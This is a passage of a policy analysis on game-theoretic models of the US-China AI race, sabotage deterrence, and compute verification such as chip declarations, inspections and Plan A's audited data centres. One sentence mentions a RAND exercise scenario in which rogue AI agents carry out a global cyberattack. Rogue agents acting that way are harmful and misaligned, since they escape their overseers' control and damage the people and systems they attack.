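Several researchers have modeled the US-China AI contest as a game between two governments. Most of their models leave out spying and assume that the governments know what is at stake, and either know how far ahead each side is or would have no use for that information. The main exception is Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which works out how much monitoring an agreement would need and when it would cost too much.

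### When racing and sabotage pay

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In this game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium, when neither would change its choice alone, each sabotages the other.

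In Root's one-shot game, both sides sabotage each other, whereas MAIM's proponents want the threat of sabotage to make its use unnecessary. Better spying would not change this result, because a government certain that its rival was cooperating would still gain by sabotaging it.

Root finds that repetition makes the contest less stable, although it often helps cooperation in games by letting players punish earlier cheating. AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike also make the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

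Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask how large such risks must be. In their model, two identical countries each choose once between a baseline program and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. They choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice, and have the same beliefs about the benefits and dangers. Exactly one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

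The table uses invented numbers to show how the game changes with the danger of accelerating. Reaching AGI first is worth 100 and reaching it second is worth 40. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first, and if both or neither accelerate, the odds are even. An AGI from an accelerated program also lowers both countries' payoffs, by 10 when the danger is low and by 70 when it is high.

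| What the two countries do | Payoff if a rushed AGI costs 10 | Payoff if it costs 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 80 | 32 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 44 | −4 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, but at 70, matching the rival is best. This fits Abraham and colleagues' general finding that once the perceived cost exceeds the first-mover advantage, countries may still race but cooperation becomes more stable.

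Information about the rival is useful only when the cost is high. At a cost of 70, a government should hold back unless it is about 90% sure that its rival is accelerating, so two governments that both believed the cost was that high could hold back even with quite poor intelligence. If they thought the cost was 10, they would race even with perfect intelligence.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger won't help once the race is under way. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 1,000. Deploying first is worth

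0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230

and letting the rival deploy first is worth −300. Deploying is better by 70, and it would still be better by 70 if the disaster cost 10,000, because both countries suffer the disaster whoever causes it. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse.

Tan presents this as a failure of the logic behind mutual assured destruction, which holds that a large enough shared disaster restrains everyone. Part of this criticism does not apply to MAIM, because sabotage hurts only the racing state and so its harm does not cancel out. One of Tan's remedies, making the developer that causes a disaster privately liable, works for the same reason, though the liability would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster.

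Tan's result also depends on each government being nearly certain that its rival will deploy. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if the chance that the rival deploys is below about 77%. A government that could see its rival holding back would therefore have a reason to hold back too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. The result depends mainly on how bad the two states think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.

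For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

- below a cost of about 1.6, both race;
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does;
- above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

More doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier. Doubling the model's measure of that doubt lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. A joint pause is harder when one side clearly leads. If the frontrunner would win 73% of the time, the laggard won't join a pause until the cost reaches 2.8, because racing is its best chance of catching up. With a much larger gap, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races.

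In this model, both states know the size of the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, which fits earlier work finding that teams racing to build AI take more risks when they know too much about each other's progress. If so, the spying that makes a threat of sabotage believable could also tempt a government to race when it learns it is only just behind. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a moratorium in both states' interest might still fail if neither could verify it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

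### Hidden intentions

*Demonstrating Restraint* concerns what the United States would do with overwhelming power, which can't be observed by satellite. In the theory it draws on, a state's willingness to exploit an advantage is its hidden "type". A restrained United States would want to prove its type so that rivals don't attack first, but an aggressive one would also want to look restrained.

Suppose Washington promises not to threaten China's survival and would lose 50 in reputation if it broke the promise. If an aggressive government would gain 500 by breaking it, restrained and aggressive governments would both make the promise, and Beijing would learn nothing from it. The promise would be informative only if the loss exceeded 500. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the power shift problem. Power might also turn a restrained government into an aggressive one, which the paper calls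 the type shift problem.

The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its position later. A rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does.

Better monitoring of data centers would do little to settle doubts about a rival's intentions, and rivals can misread a government's signals. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

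### How long a pause can last

Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but to leave an unstable final stage in which one side could break out. Gan calculates how much time the other side would have to respond. In his model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause capability research and continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capability research. If monitors detect this in time, the other country can resume too, and the open race restarts. Neither side uses sabotage.

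The follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, twice its original lag, because its progress slows as the gap closes. At first, 81% of that progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up, it has fewer of the leader's ideas left to learn and must rely on its own research, which is much slower.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during the pause, and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. After two years the follower has 16 times the compute and its research runs four times as fast. Ideas from the leader don't spread any faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half, to 5.74 months. The visible gap between the two countries' models does not change.

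Whether the pause survives depends on four payoffs, which are the same for both countries:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement;
- 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side does not answer;
- 1.0 in an open race;
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances.

If monitors catch a secret program with probability p, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, or p ≥ 0.32

So a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter. Monitors have to reach it before the follower catches up, and the less time they have, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring must be. With Gan's assumed prices, each country's cost is 10.34 divided by the number of months available. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the agreement needs a window of at least

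10.34 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the agreement would last until month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause would then remain, too few for a secret program to catch up before the pause ends. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

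Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the price of monitoring himself. The dates are therefore illustrations, and they are sensitive to his assumptions. If a country needed two months to restart its program after a finding, the last date would be month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The effect would be the same if compute doubled every three months. If both countries also verifiably did the same amount of safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test case.

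China is probably a stronger follower than the one in Gan's main example, whose own research runs as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, China has received about 14% as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If their research compute is in the same proportion, China's own research would run at

√0.14 ≈ 0.37

of the American speed. Gan reports that the agreement lasts until month 8.0 for a follower at 0.27 and until month 2.5 for one at 0.42, so on these assumptions a pause with China would last well under a year.

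With a 32% chance of detection, a secret program would still succeed about two times in three. That risk deters a government that weighs payoffs as the governments in Gan's model do, but it would not reassure one that feared for its survival. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2 from the start.

Gan's conclusions depend partly on the assumption that being overtaken is a strategic loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader but still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced AI first. The brief lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it.

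The other assumption is that governments put the risk of catastrophe in an open race at 40%, whereas the risk in Gan's simulation is 80%. A leader that believed the 80% figure would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause would make a race less dangerous, and the threat would become credible after 6.1 months. The agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

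### What players do in exercises

Since 2019, academics have run Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which people play governments and companies responding to a developing scenario. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This supports the proponents' view that frightened states would attack, but in those games the prospect of attack had not deterred the leader from going ahead.

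Abecassis has observed that sabotage in exercises slowed AI projects without halting them. The organizers' rules or judgment usually determine how much damage an attack does, so these results are better evidence of what players attempt than of what sabotage would achieve.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises cast participants as a US president's senior security advisers during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which they had to judge whether claims about China's AI capabilities were true. Another *Infinite Potential* report, on the Robot Insurgency scenario, covers a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Players in both exercises lacked information that most of the formal models assume players have.

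None of these directly tests MAIM. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would be most useful if the organizers sometimes gave the American team a false alarm and sometimes hid a real project from it.

Other RAND work explores ways to make the rivalry more stable, including the resilience that Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend. The example based on Abraham and colleagues' model shows why resilience could help. If it raised the value of being second from 40 to 80, holding back together would be worth 90 and accelerating alone 88, even if a rushed AGI meant a loss of only 10. Cooperation would then be stable without either side learning anything new about the other.

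### Which results depend on noisy monitoring

| Model | What each government can see | What unreliable monitoring would change |
|---|---|---|
| Root, one-shot game | Not the other's choice | Nothing. Sabotage pays against any rival. |
| Abraham and colleagues | Not the other's choice, but the same payoffs and risks | Nothing while racing always pays. If cooperation is stable, bad intelligence could upset it. |
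| Tan | That the rival is racing | Doubt about the rival would give a reason to wait. |
| Roussel and colleagues | The exact capability gap | Possibly more room for a moratorium, by their own conjecture |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Not the leader's intentions | Little. The doubt is about motives. |
| Gan | A secret advance, but only sometimes | Missed warnings set the end date. False alarms never happen. |

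*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a stable standoff based on sabotage requires each side to see enough of the other's AI projects, but none of these models tests that condition against both missed detections and false alarms. Gan comes closest, and he says that false findings could make cooperation harder.

His example can be extended to show how much harder. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a false finding ends the pause and restarts the race, whatever the two countries have been doing. That would spoil a secret program as often as an honest pause, so a 32% chance of detection is still enough to deter. But the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the window the agreement needs rises to

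10.34 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 8.6 months

The agreement would then fail at month 12 instead of month 18.9. The agreement could not start if the chance of a false finding were above about 43%.

A credible threat of sabotage would make the agreement last longer. If a country caught cheating received a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would deter cheating. The agreement would then need a window of only 4.4 months and would hold until about month 30. But a false finding of cheating would lead to an attack on a country that had kept its word, whereas in Gan's version it would only restart the race.

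## Whether rivals could be made to show more

Gan's pause depends on monitors that both countries have agreed to admit. The United States and China have admitted none, but MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to change that. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat gives a state "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", such as inspection, so the state does not have to rely on spies alone.

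Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, objects that this is circular:

1. A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the red line.
2. If the red line is an intelligence recursion, the state can't tell without inspections or something like them.
3. The rival will accept inspections only under a threat that already works.

The objection is sound for a state that can see nothing. But governments can already see large data centers and estimate chip stocks, so they may know enough to start pressing rivals to show more.

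### Ways out of the circle

A state could try to obtain inspections by threatening targets it can already see. Abecassis considers threats against ordinary AI projects or against targets outside AI. For example, Washington could announce that it would act against any very large data center whose owner refused inspectors. It would not need spies to learn of a refusal. But few people would believe that the United States would attack a Chinese cloud service for declining a visit, so the difficulty would be its willingness to act rather than monitoring. Abecassis calls such coercion unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and says any openness it produced would need the utmost scrutiny.

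Iran accepted much stricter nuclear inspections in 2015, after years of sanctions on its oil exports and banks. China is far less exposed to economic pressure than Iran was, and it can retaliate. Washington could instead offer chips in return for site visits, but that offer may be losing its value. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under an export license.

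A state could also start with small measures that signal concern. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend mild early sabotage, but sabotage has a poor record of making states more open. Iraq hid its nuclear work after the Osirak raid, and inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. A private question or a public protest is less likely to make the rival hide more.

The most promising way out is the interest that a harmless state has in avoiding false alarms. Take the earlier illustrative model, in which sabotage costs its victim 100 and a rival mistakenly sabotages a harmless state 20% of the time. If inspections cut that to 2%, the harmless state gains

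(0.20 − 0.02) × 100 = 18

and should invite inspectors if the visits cost it less than 18 in lost secrets and security. A racing state that opened up would raise its own chance of sabotage, perhaps from 60% to 95%, so it would refuse. The refusal would then be informative, and nobody would have needed to monitor the red line beforehand.

This depends on the harmless state expecting to be attacked by mistake. If it put the chance at 5% instead of 20%, it would gain only 3. American and Chinese developers don't behave as though sabotage were likely, so the incentive is probably weak today. Harmless states also refuse to show more for other reasons. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons left in 2002, but he had obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he didn't want Iran to learn how weak he was.

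### What each measure would show

Inspectors have to check what happens at the sites a government declares and make sure it has no others. Most of the proposed measures are much better at checking declared sites than at finding undeclared ones.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflights | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | What the chips are doing, and disguised sites | Aircraft and sensors exist, but no US-China agreement does |
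| Declared chip inventories | How many chips a government admits to, and where | Chips it leaves out | Could start at once, though checking them would take longer |
| Data center inspection | The number and type of chips in a building | Most of what they compute, and other buildings | Could start at once, given access |
| AI verifiers | Whether the computing follows an agreed rule | Undeclared sites, and flaws in the verifier | Research and early tests |
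| Plan A's audited clusters | Where nearly all chips are and how their owners use them | A small hidden remainder | One to two years of development |

Hendrycks and his colleagues offer the Open Skies Treaty as a model for overflights. A member had to give at least 72 hours' notice of a flight, and the host could restrict the route only for reasons of flight safety. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, about as sharp as the satellite images Epoch AI uses to measure cooling fans. Flights would therefore add little to photographs of known data centers, but they could provide sharper infrared images than commercial satellites do, which would show which cooling units were running. An operator with three days' notice could still idle some of its chips. The United States also complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border,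 and gave this as one reason for leaving the treaty, which China never joined.

Declarations are simpler. Each government would list its AI chips by type and location, and the other would compare the list with sales records. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips are the natural thing to declare because frontier AI can't do without them and they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's estimated stock, would complicate its declaration. Declaring them would reveal to American prosecutors which companies had bought them, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty first. If Beijing left them out, its list would be short by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Chips that could prove their location would help only where owners had them installed and switched on.

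Inspectors could check a declared site without opening every server. Suppose the owner of a cluster with 12,500 servers has secretly moved 2% of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 150 entries from the declared list at random, the chance that at least one server is missing is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A visit would also show which chips a building holds, the largest uncertainty in estimates from satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. They would not reveal what the chips were computing, and an inspector allowed to read the code and logs to find out would also learn trade secrets.

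AI verifiers are meant to check a facility without exposing its secrets. Hendrycks and his colleagues imagine an AI that examines code and commands on site and reports only whether the facility is complying. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and think people are less suited to the job because they might learn or leak secrets. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment for nuclear inspections that worked on a similar principle. It measured a sealed warhead component and showed inspectors only a red or green light. The governments never put it into use.

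Newer designs rely more on cryptography. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes one in which devices record the traffic on a data center's network. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspectors only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered a record. Inspectors can later demand a random sample. The owner enters it into a sealed computing environment, which repeats the computation and reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that people must still guard the site and check the wiring, because a cable that bypassed the recorders would defeat the design.

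The verification equipment is not ready. Some designs would regularly wipe the chips' memory so that an operator couldn't build up a secret training run a little at a time. In an early test by Amodo Design, a hardware firm, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for a red team that would publish its results, including failures.

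A verifier also needs the right rule. Many designs aim to allow inference and forbid training, and thousands of AIs doing AI research would count as inference. The rule would stop them from training large successors at the monitored site, but they could still look for better algorithms and send them to a hidden cluster. To catch a recursion itself, the verifier would have to judge what the AIs were working on, which is much harder than recognizing training.

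### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI without having to trust each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, the two countries would license every buyer of new AI chips and trace existing chips. They would then move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check the monitoring equipment. Auditors would also watch the chip factories.

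The plan doesn't rely on a threat of sabotage to get started. According to the plan, the United States would propose the arrangement after several frightening advances. China would agree because it shares American worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That avoids Abecassis's circle, but only if the United States voluntarily gives up its lead.

The planners estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Applied to China's estimated stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, the hidden remainder would be

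0.015 × 2,000,000 = 30,000

In the earlier calculation, 10,000 fast AI researchers needed about 26,000 chips, so a project of this size would have almost nothing left for experiments. The planners think it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But 98.5% looks optimistic for China. *How to Catch a GPU* estimated that analysts would fail to trace about 5% of chips worldwide, and smuggled chips don't appear in the customer records that the planners would use. The planners say in *Additional research for Plan A* that their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

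Cost seems a smaller obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the plan's estimate that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center, or $10 million to $100 million on a $10 billion site. In Gan's model, cheap monitoring lets a pause last.

Time may be the larger obstacle. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, so a program that began in July 2026 would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The same group's forecasters now expect companies to prefer AI researchers to the best human ones in 2027.

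Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no such system can do without trust. Each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

### When the inspection map is a target list

That last worry is an old one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit costly weapons because the monitoring needed to assure each side that the other is complying can also reveal what to attack or how to gain an edge. Often no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, so the rivals keep arming. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 war, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold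 War.

Iraq's fears had some basis. In early 1999, press reports revealed that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed buildings belonging to those services a few weeks earlier.

Declaring the addresses of the largest American data centers would reveal little, because they are already public. China would reveal much more, because most of the chips it is estimated to have are in buildings that no outside analyst has examined, and a full declaration would give Washington their addresses. Inspections would also show each side details useful for sabotage, such as which halls do the research, how power and cooling reach them, and where the operator keeps its backups.

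The model of a state deciding whether to attack shows when this becomes dangerous. In that model, one alarm raised a government's belief that its rival was racing to 30%, and the government attacked only above 40%. Suppose that inspectors find nothing, and that they would have caught a real race 80% of the time. The government's belief falls to about 8%. But what the inspectors learned might also raise an attack's chance of success from 50% to 90%, which would lower the threshold for attacking from 40% to 22%. The government's belief is still well below that threshold while inspections continue. If the agreement collapses, the next alarm brings the belief back to 30%, which is now enough for the government to attack, because it still has the information from the inspections. A state that expects an agreement to be short-lived therefore has good reason to refuse inspectors, even if it has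 nothing to hide.

MAIM's proponents can accept part of this, since they want AI projects to stay open to sabotage. Plan A goes further. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy the other's new computing capacity, either with kill switches it controlled or by attacking data centers the other had built in a third country, where an attack would not start a war. American sites might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This makes an attack less bloody, but also more tempting. A switch that always worked and cost its user only 4 would lower the belief needed to justify an attack to 4%, and the watching government starts each year at 5%. Fear that the rival would use its own switch in return would have to restrain it.

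Verifiers that report only whether a developer is complying reduce the risk of theft more than the risk of attack, because they can keep the developer's code private but inspectors still have to know where its facility is.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to have a way of reaching each other when something goes wrong. Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the meeting launched a dialogue on AI but left many of the hardest questions, including technology competition, unresolved.

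The United States and China each put their September agreement in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text promises the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese text "in November". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or commits either country to disclose chips, data centers or test results.

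The channel could still prevent some false alarms. Washington could now ask Beijing about a chip stockpile like the one in Arnold's example before acting on it. But a government that was racing would also have an innocent answer ready, so the channel would be much more useful with some way to check the answers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on arms limits that satellites could verify until 1972.

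Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"; AsiaOne's report cites his remarks but no written text. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

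Even a detailed written agreement would not help anyone see a rival's AI research, because it concerns the use of weapons. An outsider could hardly check whether a person had approved a strike. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. This gives those firms another reason to conceal what they use.

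IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center, where engineers could test methods before negotiators promise them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
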